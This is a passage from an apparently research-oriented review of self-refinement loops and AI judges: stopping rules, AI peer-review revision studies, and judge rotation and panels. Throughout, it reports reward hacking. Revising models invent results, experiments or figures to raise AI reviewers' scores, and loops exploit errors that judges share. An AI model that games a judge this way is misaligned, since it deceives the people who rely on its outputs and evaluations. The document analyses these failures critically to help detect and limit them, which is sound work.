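| Scientific evidence found (GPT-4.1) | 74 | 80 | 84 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Relevant policy sentences found (GPT-4.1) | 45 | 52 | 58 | 63 | 65 | 66 |
| Chosen policy sentences that were relevant (GPT-4.1) | 68 | 61 | 57 | 54 | 54 | 53 |
| Graduate-level science questions (R1-Distill-Qwen-14B) | 59.6 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 | – | – |
| Graduate-level science questions (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | 53.3 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 54.1 | – | – |
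| Agent tasks passed (revised instructions) | 67.3 | 70.7 | 76.6 | 75.3 | – | – |

The privacy results show that the best number of rounds depends on what the user needs. With each round, GPT-4.1 found more of the relevant sentences but also chose more irrelevant ones. After the first round, its accuracy at deciding whether the policy answered the question at all fell from 70% to 63%. When Dewri removed the criterion for full coverage, the final selection contained far fewer irrelevant sentences but only about half as many relevant ones. The revisions followed the criteria, so a user who cared more about precision should have changed the criteria or not revised at all.

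The largest model that Wang and colleagues tested improved or held steady through all three rounds on each of four sets of questions. The two smaller models often peaked after one or two rounds. This suggests that stronger models can benefit from more rounds, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters and its late gains were sometimes tiny. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition, the third round raised its accuracy from 59.33% to 60.00%, or one more correct answer in 150.

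Small declines need the same caution. The percentages in *Write, Execute, Refine* imply a test of about 150 agent tasks, so the drop after the third revision is about two tasks.

Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, also found that the quality of Llama 3.3 70B's responses leveled off after about three rounds. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4o-mini judged the quality and Park counted only responses that the loop had already scored as better at following instructions.

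Vague requests for improvement had more extreme effects. Javaji and colleagues ran 12 turns with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B, on 50 problems each in coding, math and scientific ideas. After the first turn, the model received only its previous output and an instruction such as "improve it", without the original task. The stronger models' code had its highest test pass rates on the first turn, up to 90% for Claude, and those rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague prompts, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Hiding the task probably caused part of the collapse, as with Kumar and colleagues' uninformed judge.

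In math, later turns seemed to help. Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the 12 turns, and to about 82% when it was told to explain each step in more detail. These figures are doubtful because the problems were of olympiad difficulty and Gemini, which graded the answers against a reference solution, gave Llama's final reasoning only 3.7 out of 10 on average.

Feedback from tests can justify more rounds. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that translates compiled programs back into a compiler's intermediate code. The share of translations that ran correctly rose from 56.9% to 94.5% after five rounds of feedback, and only to 95.0% after seven. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, had three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, revise code over ten rounds to make it run faster and use less memory. A test suite scored each version, and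 most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

Later rounds of revision can help even when the first round gains little. In *GameAnything* (2026), two models that build video games, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained about one point in the first round, which could have been chance. After three rounds, their total gains were 14.8 and 7.6 points. But switching from Qwen to DeepSeek was a better investment than revising Qwen's output, because Qwen scored only 50.0 after three rounds at $1.90 per task, while DeepSeek scored 51.4 without revision at $0.26.

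### Keeping only the revisions the judge prefers

A loop can also check each revision before accepting it. Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, designed one that works as follows:

1. A model criticizes an answer and rewrites it.
2. The same model compares the old and new versions on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
3. If it prefers the new version, that version becomes the current answer and the loop continues.
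4. If it doesn't, the loop stops and returns the old version. The loop also stops after ten rounds.

The loop was meant to produce better training data, but it changes no weights itself. The researchers compared its final answers, which took an average of 3.4 rounds, with the best of ten fresh answers from the same model. GPT-4 preferred the revised answer 98.4% of the time.

This win rate doesn't establish that quality rose. GPT-4 took no part in the loop, but it may share the loop judge's preferences. If both models overrate answers that look thorough, revised answers that look more thorough will win even if they are no more accurate. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the improvement. A judge could pick the revised answer every time because its formatting is slightly neater.

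The results are clearer when answers can be checked against a key. When the task was to form an acronym from a title, the loop's answers were right 81.2% of the time, against 74.8% for single fresh answers. On three other sets of questions, GPT-4 preferred the loop's answers to single fresh ones 85% to 89% of the time. Those sets had no answer key or human ratings, so we can't tell how much of that preference reflects better answers.

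The judge's verdicts also became less reliable in later rounds. Cayir and colleagues had the judge compare successive versions a second time, in random order. It always picked the first revision over the original, but within four rounds its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell to 80%. When it compared the final answer with the revision it had rejected, agreement was near 50%, the level expected by chance.

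The loop therefore stops partly by chance. If the judge accepts half of all revisions after they stop improving the text, the loop accepts one needless revision on average before it stops. If a bias toward longer or more polished text makes the judge accept 80%, the average is four, ignoring the limit of ten rounds.

### When to stop

The following table is invented. It shows average results for 200 tasks, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The outside score comes from a check that is not used in the loop.

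| Round | Judge score | Outside score | Text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 60 | 58 | – |
| 1 | 71 | 66 | 31% |
| 2 | 78 | 70 | 18% |
| 3 | 83 | 71 | 9% |
| 4 | 88 | 69 | 5% |
| 5 | 91 | 66 | 1% |
| 6 | 91 | 65 | 1% |

A fixed cap of three rounds happens to give the best drafts, with a quality of 71. Stopping when the judge's score reaches 90 takes five rounds and gives a quality of 66. Waiting for two rounds in a row with less than 2% of the text changed takes all six rounds and gives 65. All of these beat the first draft, so comparing only the first and last versions would hide the loss after round 3.

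A fixed cap needs no judgment about any particular draft. It limits both the cost and the opportunity to exploit the judge, but it gives easy and hard tasks the same number of rounds. Hammar and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between improvement and cost. In their model, another round is worthwhile if

$$\beta\,\big(E[x_{k+1} \mid x_k] - x_k\big) > c.$$

Here $x_k$ is the best score so far, $E[x_{k+1} \mid x_k]$ is the expected best score after one more round, $\beta$ is the value of one unit of score, and $c$ is the cost of the round. Looking one round ahead is enough because the program keeps the best version and expected gains shrink as the score rises. A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent. If a full unit of score is worth 50 cents, the loop should continue as long as the expected gain is more than 0.02. In the experiment, $x_k$ came from tests. If it came from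 an AI judge instead, the same rule would allow rounds that only inflate the score.

Stopping when the text stops changing avoids wasted rounds. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. With randomness in word choice turned off, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. They had told the model to leave good sentences alone, which made this outcome more likely.

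When a text stops changing, that shows only that this model, under this prompt, makes no further changes. If the generator misses an invented cleaning figure in the vacuum summary, it can return the same false sentence every round. Wu and colleagues checked quality on ten abstracts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the final version every time, but that is again the judgment of one AI judge. The amount of rewriting is also a poor guide to quality. In *ATLAS*, the translations' textual similarity to the reference code stayed at about 51% while the share that ran correctly rose by 37.6 percentage points.

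Stopping once the judge passes a draft is riskier, because it selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a bad draft 10% of the time, independently in each round. If the drafts never improve, the chance that one passes within six rounds is $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47%. Systematic errors are worse. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4 gave a perfect score to the self-contradictory mouse translation.

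Where a good outside check exists, the best rule is to stop when the check's score peaks. The program has to save every draft, because a peak can be identified only after a later round scores worse. In the invented table, it would run at least four rounds and return the draft from round 3. It should also continue after one bad round, given the slow start in *GameAnything* and the small fluctuations in most tests.

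If an outside check decides when to stop revising each answer, it becomes part of the selection, and its errors inflate the winning score. As in calibrating best-of-n, it is safer to find once, on a sample of tasks, the number of rounds at which the check's score peaks, cap revision at that number, and measure the result on different tasks.

### Several rounds or one large sample?

With a fixed budget, a user can run more rounds or sample more independent answers. Suppose a program runs $K$ rounds of $N$ candidates and starts each new round from the best candidate of the previous one. This takes $KN$ judgments, the same as a single best-of-$KN$ run. But later rounds build on earlier winners, so they can reach answers that the generator would almost never write from scratch.

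In a hypothetical example, an excellent answer needs three improvements in sequence, and each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of making the next improvement. A fresh answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing all three, so the best of 24 fresh answers has about a 2.4% chance of being excellent.

Now suppose the program uses three rounds of eight candidates. The chance that at least one of the eight makes the next improvement is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. If the judge recognizes each improvement and later revisions preserve it, the chance of having all three improvements after three rounds is at least $0.57^3$, or about 18%.

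The same arithmetic applies when revisions exploit the judge. The three steps could be dropping a qualification, inventing a cleaning figure and attributing that figure to an invented laboratory. If the judge rewards each step, three rounds make answers with all three changes at least 180 times as common as they are among fresh answers, whereas best-of-24 can make them at most 24 times as common. Selecting from a large sample can already push true quality past its peak, and repeated rounds can push it further with the same number of judgments.

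Revising in rounds loses its advantage if the generator can't build on its drafts. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models most affected by errors in its context, became less accurate with each round of revision. The most common answer among independent attempts, which can be chosen without a judge, became steadily more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

For other models, the two approaches can perform about equally well. Wang and colleagues compared their refinement method with a vote among 32 independent answers, using roughly similar amounts of compute. With the 14-billion-parameter model, voting scored 62% on the AIME to refinement's 60%, while refinement scored 63.0% on the science questions to voting's 60.3%.

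## What happens when research papers are revised to satisfy an AI reviewer?

Revising a paper for an AI reviewer usually raises its average score, but part of the reported gain often comes from noise in the scores or from picking the best of several versions. Some revisions do improve the paper, most plausibly when the system can run new experiments.

Peer review is the most complete practical example of a revision loop. The documents are long, reviewers explain their objections in writing, and many papers have public scores from human reviewers. Those scores are a weak measure of quality, though. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) studied 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major conferences on language technology. They found a correlation of only 0.26 between the scores that different people gave the same paper.

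AI reviewers also tend to give higher scores than people do. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. On a ten-point scale, scores averaged 7.3 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.3 from human reviewers.

### Ten rounds of editing, and ten of none

Hatzel and colleagues used one model, Qwen3.6-35B, as both reviewer and editor. In each of ten rounds, the model reviewed the paper, chose one kind of edit from a list and proposed a change. The same model, under a third prompt, then checked that the kind of edit was permitted and that the text it replaced appeared in the paper. The researchers compared the overall score before the first edit with the score after the tenth, on a 1-to-5 scale with half points.

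In the strictest setting, the editor could make only surface changes, such as clarifying a sentence or moving a passage. The score rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. As a control, the researchers had the model review the unedited papers repeatedly.

| Treatment | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Surface edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
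| Looser instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

After surface edits, 36% of scores rose, but 27% rose with no editing (first row). The edits had a real but small effect, increasing the number of rises by about 9 per 100 papers and reducing the number of falls by about 6.

Qwen was a particularly noisy reviewer. When it reviewed each unedited paper three times with the same instructions, its scores differed for 79% of the papers, and by more than half a point for 20%. Its scores were also poor estimates of the human scores. Averaged over five prompts, Qwen missed the mean human score by 0.74 points, whereas guessing 2.5 for every paper would have missed by 0.68.

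When the editor was allowed to fabricate, it mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run. The improvement was not statistically significant overall, but it was among the papers that human reviewers had rejected. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the invented experiments may have made the papers inconsistent, which the AI reviewer penalized, and that the editor's safety training may have kept it from inventing bolder evidence.

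No human rated the revised papers, so the experiment can't show whether the surface edits improved them. A clearer explanation or a more sensible order can help readers, even though the research is unchanged.

### Papers chosen for their low scores

Review Arcade put every paper through the revision loop. Many systems revise only the papers that the AI reviewer rejected, which makes the next score likely to rise even if the revision has no effect.

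Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference with 100 human-written ICLR papers and a set of LLM-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 played the reviewers and the area chair, who summarizes the reviews. A paper passed if its average score was at least 6 out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 used the reviews to revise the papers that failed, and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed them again. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 LLM-written ones.

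A paper's score depends partly on the paper and partly on luck. Papers that score below a cutoff are more likely than the rest to have had bad luck. That luck doesn't carry over to a second review, so their average score tends to rise even if nobody changes a word, an effect called regression to the mean.

A simple formula gives the rise to expect without any revision:

$$\text{expected gain} = (1 - r)(\mu - \bar{s}).$$

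Here $\mu$ is the average first score of all papers in the group, $\bar{s}$ is the average first score of those that failed, and $r$ is the correlation between two independent reviews of the same unedited paper. If the reviewer is perfectly consistent, $r$ is 1 and the expected gain is zero. If its scores are pure noise, $r$ is 0 and the failed papers are expected to rise to the group average.

The human-written papers in *LLM-REVal* averaged 5.94 and the LLM-written ones 6.21. Li, Gu and colleagues did not have the failed papers reviewed again without revision, so $r$ is unknown. The following table shows how much regression to the mean would contribute at three possible values of $r$.

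| Papers | Reported gain | Expected without revision, r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| LLM-written | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Regression to the mean could explain the whole gain for the LLM-written papers if $r$ were about 0.3. It can't explain all of the gain for the human-written papers, which is larger than even a completely random reviewer would produce on average. Some of that gain probably came from the revision, but 35 papers are too few to say how much.

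Three other reviewers scored the LLM-written papers before and after revision. GPT-4o's average rose by 0.10 points and Qwen3's by 0.19, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's did not rise. The papers had not been selected for low scores from these reviewers, and all three gave the original versions an average above the passing mark. Regression to the mean could therefore explain their smaller gains. But the revisions also followed DeepSeek-R1's advice, so they may have suited its preferences better than those of the other models.

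In Review Arcade, by comparison, human reviewers had rejected about a third of the papers. When Qwen reviewed those papers again without edits, 26% of the scores rose and 29% fell. The papers had not been selected for Qwen scores that were low by chance, so there was no reason to expect more scores to rise than fall.

Regression to the mean also complicates evidence from real use. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a live platform that gives authors AI reviews within hours. Resubmitted papers generally had higher median scores than first submissions, which the platform's developers take as a sign that authors used the feedback well. That may be true, but authors have more reason to resubmit after a disappointing score, and those papers would tend to score higher the second time even if the revisions didn't improve them.

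### Did the complaints go away because of the revision?

*LLM-REVal* includes a human check of what the revisions changed. GPT-5 sorted the reviewer's complaints about the 22 LLM-written papers into 133 that the reviewer raised again after the revision and 117 that it dropped. For each dropped complaint, two of the researchers compared the relevant paragraphs before and after the revision, and they agreed that the revision was an improvement in 81 of the 117 cases.

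This is better evidence than a higher score, because people looked at the text. It also implies that nearly a third of the complaints disappeared without an improvement that both researchers could see. Li, Gu and colleagues report the result as 81 of 174 issues that could be fixed by changing the text, or 47%, but their counts add up to 194 such issues, which would make it 42%.

The check has other limits. The raters were co-authors of the study, they compared paragraphs instead of whole papers, and they did not look for new faults elsewhere in the paper. The LLM-written papers also contained no real results, because the system predicted the outcomes of its experiments and wrote them up to save time and computing costs. A revision could therefore explain a finding more clearly even though the finding was not real.

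Some of the gain may have come from style alone. In a separate test, a language model polished 40% of the text in human-written papers while preserving the content, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. These papers started below the group average, so regression to the mean could again explain part of the rise.

DeepSeek-R1's preference for LLM-written text makes this more worrying. In the 15 pairs where it most strongly preferred an LLM-written paper to a human-written one on the same topic, human raters who didn't know which was which chose the human-written paper in 57% of their comparisons and the LLM-written one in 33%. Because these were the most extreme cases, the raters and DeepSeek-R1 would probably disagree less on typical pairs. Still, an LLM that rewrites a human's paper may raise the paper's score by making it sound more like LLM writing.

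### One rewrite of randomly chosen papers

Baumann and colleagues avoided regression to the mean by choosing 60 ICLR papers at random. With a random sample, noise lowers the first score as often as it raises it, so noise alone shouldn't move the average.

A model rewrote each paper once, using an AI review of the original, and nobody ran new experiments. The researchers tried two rewriting models, three reviewing models and several sets of instructions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across all combinations. Most of the changes were stylistic. The researchers inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found that some of the apparently substantive additions were made up, including results that nobody had measured.

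Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that changing only a paper's wording could raise its AI ratings, even when averaged over eight reviews of each version.

In Review Arcade, Hatzel and colleagues based the setting with looser instructions on Baumann and colleagues' approach, but it produced no clear gain. They had removed the instructions that might lead to deeper changes and allowed only one checked edit per round, whereas Baumann and colleagues had the model rewrite the whole paper at once. The experiments also used different reviewers and scales, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Baumann and colleagues' larger gain may have depended partly on the invented material.

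A loop can check for invented material before it accepts a revision. *Science or Slop?* (2026) describes a method in which a second model compares each changed paragraph with the original manuscript, the experiment outputs and the code, and keeps the change only if these sources support it. The revising model receives the location of each problem and advice on fixing it, but no target score. It may leave a passage alone if the suggested change isn't needed. In the vacuum example, a check like this would reject the cleaning figure because the data sheet doesn't contain one.

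### Revisions that include new experiments

If a reviewer points out a missing comparison, the paper needs new evidence, which rewriting can't supply. AppliedScientist revises research papers using a reviewer with no memory of earlier rounds. To get new evidence, it can edit a paper's code, run experiments and report the results.

Vats and colleagues tested this kind of revision on 30 ICLR papers, 25 rejected and 5 borderline acceptances. Human reviews from the conference guided the first revision, and an AI reviewer guided the next four. Revising one paper took about nine hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $65. The AI reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each.

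Choosing the best revision is best-of-n selection with n equal to five, so the winner's curse applies. The researchers publish round-by-round scores for ten randomly chosen papers, which give these averages:

| Version | Average score of the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

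For these papers, the last revision scored 0.5 points above the original, and the best revision scored 1.3 points above it. More than half of that 1.3-point gain came from choosing each paper's best round after seeing the scores. One paper started at 7 and its revisions scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7, so none scored higher than the original.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores could produce a gain as large as the reported one. If five scores vary around an unchanged average with a standard deviation of one point, the highest will be about 1.16 points above that average, which is also the reported gain for all 30 papers. In the ten published cases, the scores of a paper's five revisions had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Some of that variation must reflect real differences between drafts, so this doesn't prove that the gain was noise, but the figure of 6.53 is poor evidence of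 improvement by itself.

The average scores for each round are better evidence, because they don't depend on picking the best version. Across all 30 papers, the averages rose over successive rounds. They rose much less when the system received the same general request for self-criticism each time instead of a new review. Both versions of the system could run experiments, so the specific feedback seems to have made the difference. But the same reviewer wrote that feedback and scored the papers.

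Vats and colleagues also had a separate AI system, Stanford Reviewer, score the saved versions. The revising system never saw these reviews. Stanford Reviewer's scores also rose over the rounds, from 5.50 for the original papers to 6.15 for the best revisions. The researchers conclude that the gains are genuine and did not come from optimizing for a single reviewer.

That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The second reviewer makes it less likely that the revisions merely exploited a quirk of the first, but two AI systems may reward the same features. It is unclear whether 6.15 refers to the versions that the first reviewer scored highest or to those with the highest Stanford scores. If the latter, selection inflates this gain too. Stanford Reviewer did not score the papers from the self-criticism condition, so there is no outside check on whether specific feedback worked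 better.

### What the new experiments could fix

AppliedScientist resolved 128 of 150 complaints about execution, such as missing comparisons, thin evidence or unclear writing. It resolved only 2 of 18 complaints about the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty.

If confident wording easily swayed the reviewer, more of the complaints about novelty would probably have disappeared as well. The researchers examined the 17 that remained in the final reviews. Fourteen cited specific earlier work. All 23 cited papers existed, and the researchers read them and judged that they supported the objections. So the complaints apparently persisted for good reasons.

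The contrast is partly built into the system, however, because its instructions forbid replacing a paper's central contribution and tell it to record a complaint as unresolved if only such a replacement would fix it. The 2 out of 18 therefore measures what revision can do while the main idea stays the same. That is still a serious limit. Vats and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the criticisms of 500 other rejected papers, and it attributed 48% of the rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both.

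One published review shows what a good revision can add. It covers a paper on hidden backdoors in image models, where a pattern planted in a picture makes the model fail. The revised version notes that the pattern covers a tenth of the picture, which makes even an untampered model do worse. It then separates a 76.4% loss of image quality into 30.4 percentage points from the covering and 46.0 from the backdoor. If the figures are right, this corrects a flaw in the original measurement. The reviewer also criticizes the paper for claiming perfect detection of the attack from only 15 test images.

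The AI reviewer reads only the manuscript, so it can't check whether the figures are right, whether the code ran properly, or whether the comparison was fair. It could therefore treat a weakness in execution as resolved when the revision reports a badly run experiment.

### Real and cosmetic gains

AppliedScientist's additions are the most likely to be substantive. When the system runs a comparison that a paper lacked, it gives readers new information, whatever the effect on the score. The size of the improvement is uncertain because no human reviewed the finished papers. Many of the text changes in *LLM-REVal* also seem to have improved the papers, though only in how they explained the work.

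The gains that Baumann and colleagues measured look mostly cosmetic, because the revisions mainly changed style and included no new research. Where the rewriting model invented results, the paper got worse while its score rose, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

The small gain from surface edits in Review Arcade may have come from making sound papers easier to follow, or only from bringing their style closer to what the AI reviewer prefers. The same is true of whatever gain remains for human-written papers in *LLM-REVal* after allowing for regression to the mean. Hatzel and colleagues suggest having people review both the original and edited versions of many papers. Since human reviewers agree so little, each version would need several of them, and they shouldn't know which version they are reading.

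## Does rotating, adding or strengthening judges prevent the exploitation?

Changing the judges usually reduces the exploitation but doesn't prevent it, because different AI judges often accept the same wrong answers. Developers have tried three designs. In a rotation, a different judge reviews each round or each answer. In a panel, several judges score every answer and a program combines the scores. The simplest design keeps one judge but uses a stronger model. Rotation takes about as much computation as a single judge, whereas a panel of five needs five judgments for every answer.

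### What a rotating loop pursues

To see what rotation does, we can split the score that judge $j$ gives draft $y$ into three parts:

$$s_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_j(y)$$

Here $q$ is true quality, $c$ is the shared error that all the judges make, and $u_j$ is the error peculiar to judge $j$.

Take one feature of the draft, such as its length, and let $a_j$ be the number of points judge $j$ adds for one more unit of it. Suppose revisions are small and the generator changes the feature in proportion to $a_j$, so that a round with judge $j$ changes it by $\eta a_j$. After each of $J$ judges has had one round, the total change is

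$$\eta(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_J) = J\eta\,\bar{a}.$$

A single judge with the average response $\bar{a}$ would have caused the same change in $J$ rounds. A rotating loop therefore pursues roughly the average of the judges' scores:

$$\bar{s}(y) = q(y) + c(y) + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} u_j(y)$$

The individual errors partly cancel, but the shared error keeps its full strength. In this invented example, three judges take turns reviewing the vacuum summary:

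| Change to the summary | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More length | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| More cheerful tone | +3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Invented cleaning figure | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Rotation fully cancels only the preference for length, because judges B and C favor shorter text. The text still becomes more cheerful, but a third as fast as with judge A alone. Rotation does not discourage the invented figure, because all three judges reward it.

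Real revisions are often too large for this derivation to hold exactly. If judge A's comment leads the generator to drop the words "on its low setting", comments from judges B and C may never lead it to restore them, especially if those judges aren't given the data sheet.

Rotating judges can also make exploitation more likely if the loop stops at the first pass. Suppose one of three judges passes any summary with an invented figure and the other two reject it. A loop with one judge, chosen at random, has a one-in-three chance of using the lenient judge. A loop that rotates through all three will reach that judge within three rounds. To avoid this, every judge would have to pass the same final draft, which makes the last step a panel.

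### Rotation in evaluation

The best evidence for rotation comes from using judges to rank models, where nothing optimizes against the judges. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times. The same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10.

A model's average score depends partly on which questions, answers and judges happen to go into it. For $n$ questions, $m$ answers to each question and $K$ judges drawn from a pool of $K_{\text{tot}}$, the variance of the average is

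$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}.$$

The first term comes from differences between questions, the second from differences between a model's answers to the same question, and the third from leftover noise. All three shrink as the number of questions grows. The last term comes from some judges being more lenient than others. Adding questions doesn't reduce it, but using all the judges in the pool equally eliminates it. With one judge and one answer per question, this term made up more than 94% of the variance for every model.

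Rotation uses the judges equally without having each of them score every answer. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways to allocate five judge calls per question. They repeated each method 5,000 times on random subsets of the data and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the winner in the full data.

| Use of five judge calls per question | Different model on top |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
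| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
| Judges take turns over five answers | 20% |

Rotation beat the full panel because its five calls covered five answers instead of one. The comparison doesn't count the resources needed to write those extra answers. On MindEval, a test of mental-health conversations, using a single judge changed the winner in 20% of repetitions, while the other three methods never changed it.

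These results come from scoring fixed answers, without revising them to raise a judge's score or keeping only the highest-scoring one. No published test of rotating judges inside a revision loop has been found, so the claim that such a loop optimizes the judges' average score remains a prediction.

Rotation may also help less in a loop. The method of Zhu and colleagues cancels each judge's average leniency, which doesn't affect which answer wins. The harmful errors are judges' preferences for particular kinds of answer. Their formula treats differences between judges in these preferences as leftover noise, and any preference that all five judges share remains in the panel average, which they use as the standard of correctness.

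Using a different judge for each answer would make best-of-n selection worse. Gemini gave Claude's answers on MT-Bench an average score of 9.6, while GPT-5.2 gave them 7.9. If each judge scored half of the answers to a prompt, the winner would usually come from Gemini's half, regardless of quality. All answers to the same prompt therefore need the same judge or panel.

Rotation also makes the scores in a revision loop hard to interpret. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a score can change just because the evaluator has changed. A rotating loop set to stop at a score of 9 might do so only because Gemini is the judge that round and scores more generously.

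*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a related method that looks for exploitative habits while a model trains and adds penalties for them. In counseling and creative writing, this gave better responses than the reward model alone, whereas retraining the reward model on the discovered habits didn't prevent reward hacking. This is only weak support for rotation, since the method adds penalties only for habits that have already appeared, while a rotation follows a fixed schedule.

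### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that year that it reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because the models share some errors. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed panels of smaller language models from different families. Dussert (2026) reports in *Who judges the judges?* that the Verga panel tracked human judgments better than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost.

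The value of a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of $J$ judges each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Independent judges have a $\rho$ of zero, and the variance then falls to $\sigma^2/J$. Otherwise it never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many judges join. The panel is worth as much as this number of independent judges:

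$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Three studies measured this number on fixed sets of answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people per item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that checks labels for products in online shops.

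| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Unanimous agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

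Studies differ on whether a panel is better than its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on one dataset, against 71.8% for the best judge, and 77.7% on another, against 84.2%. Kohli reconciles this with Verga and colleagues' result by arguing that they compared their panel with a typical judge. But using the best judge requires knowing which one it is, and Kohli identified it from the human labels. On the first dataset the nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel would still have been the better choice for a user without such labels.

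The earlier model of best-of-16 selection shows how much judges' shared errors reduce the quality of the selected output. Quality and each judge's error again both have a variance of 1.

| Judges | Rise in quality | Judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Three, independent errors | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Three, correlation 0.56 | 1.35 | 0.96 |
| Nine, correlation 0.39 | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Any number, correlation 0.39 | at most 1.50 | at least 0.58 |

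These figures are only illustrative, because the studies measured correlations across many tasks, while selection depends on errors among answers to the same task. Still, they suggest that a panel should reduce the gap more than it raises quality.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found this pattern in a direct test without training. SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, wrote 32 answers to each grade-school math problem, and a program kept the answer with the highest average score from the judges. Five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and they overstated the quality of the chosen answer much less. Still, the panel chose a correct answer for only 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. More complicated rules, such as using the lowest score or giving overlapping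 judges less weight, were not clearly better than the plain average. SmolLM2-360M solved only about 3% of problems on a single try, so a stronger model might give different results.

Choosing more varied judges helps to some extent. *SynthAVE* found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Among the strongest models, however, Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as similar across companies as within one. Adding five small open models to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models made more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often than those three, 71.3% of the time against 68.0%. A developer would need some labeled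 examples from the task to choose between the two panels.

### Wrong answers that every judge accepts

A panel can be stricter than a majority vote by accepting an answer only if every judge does. Zhou tested such a panel on wrong answers that Qwen3-4B gave to grade-school math problems before and after self-play training. In this training, the model judged its own answers and learned to write more like the ones it had accepted. Zhou had the model answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%.

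| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
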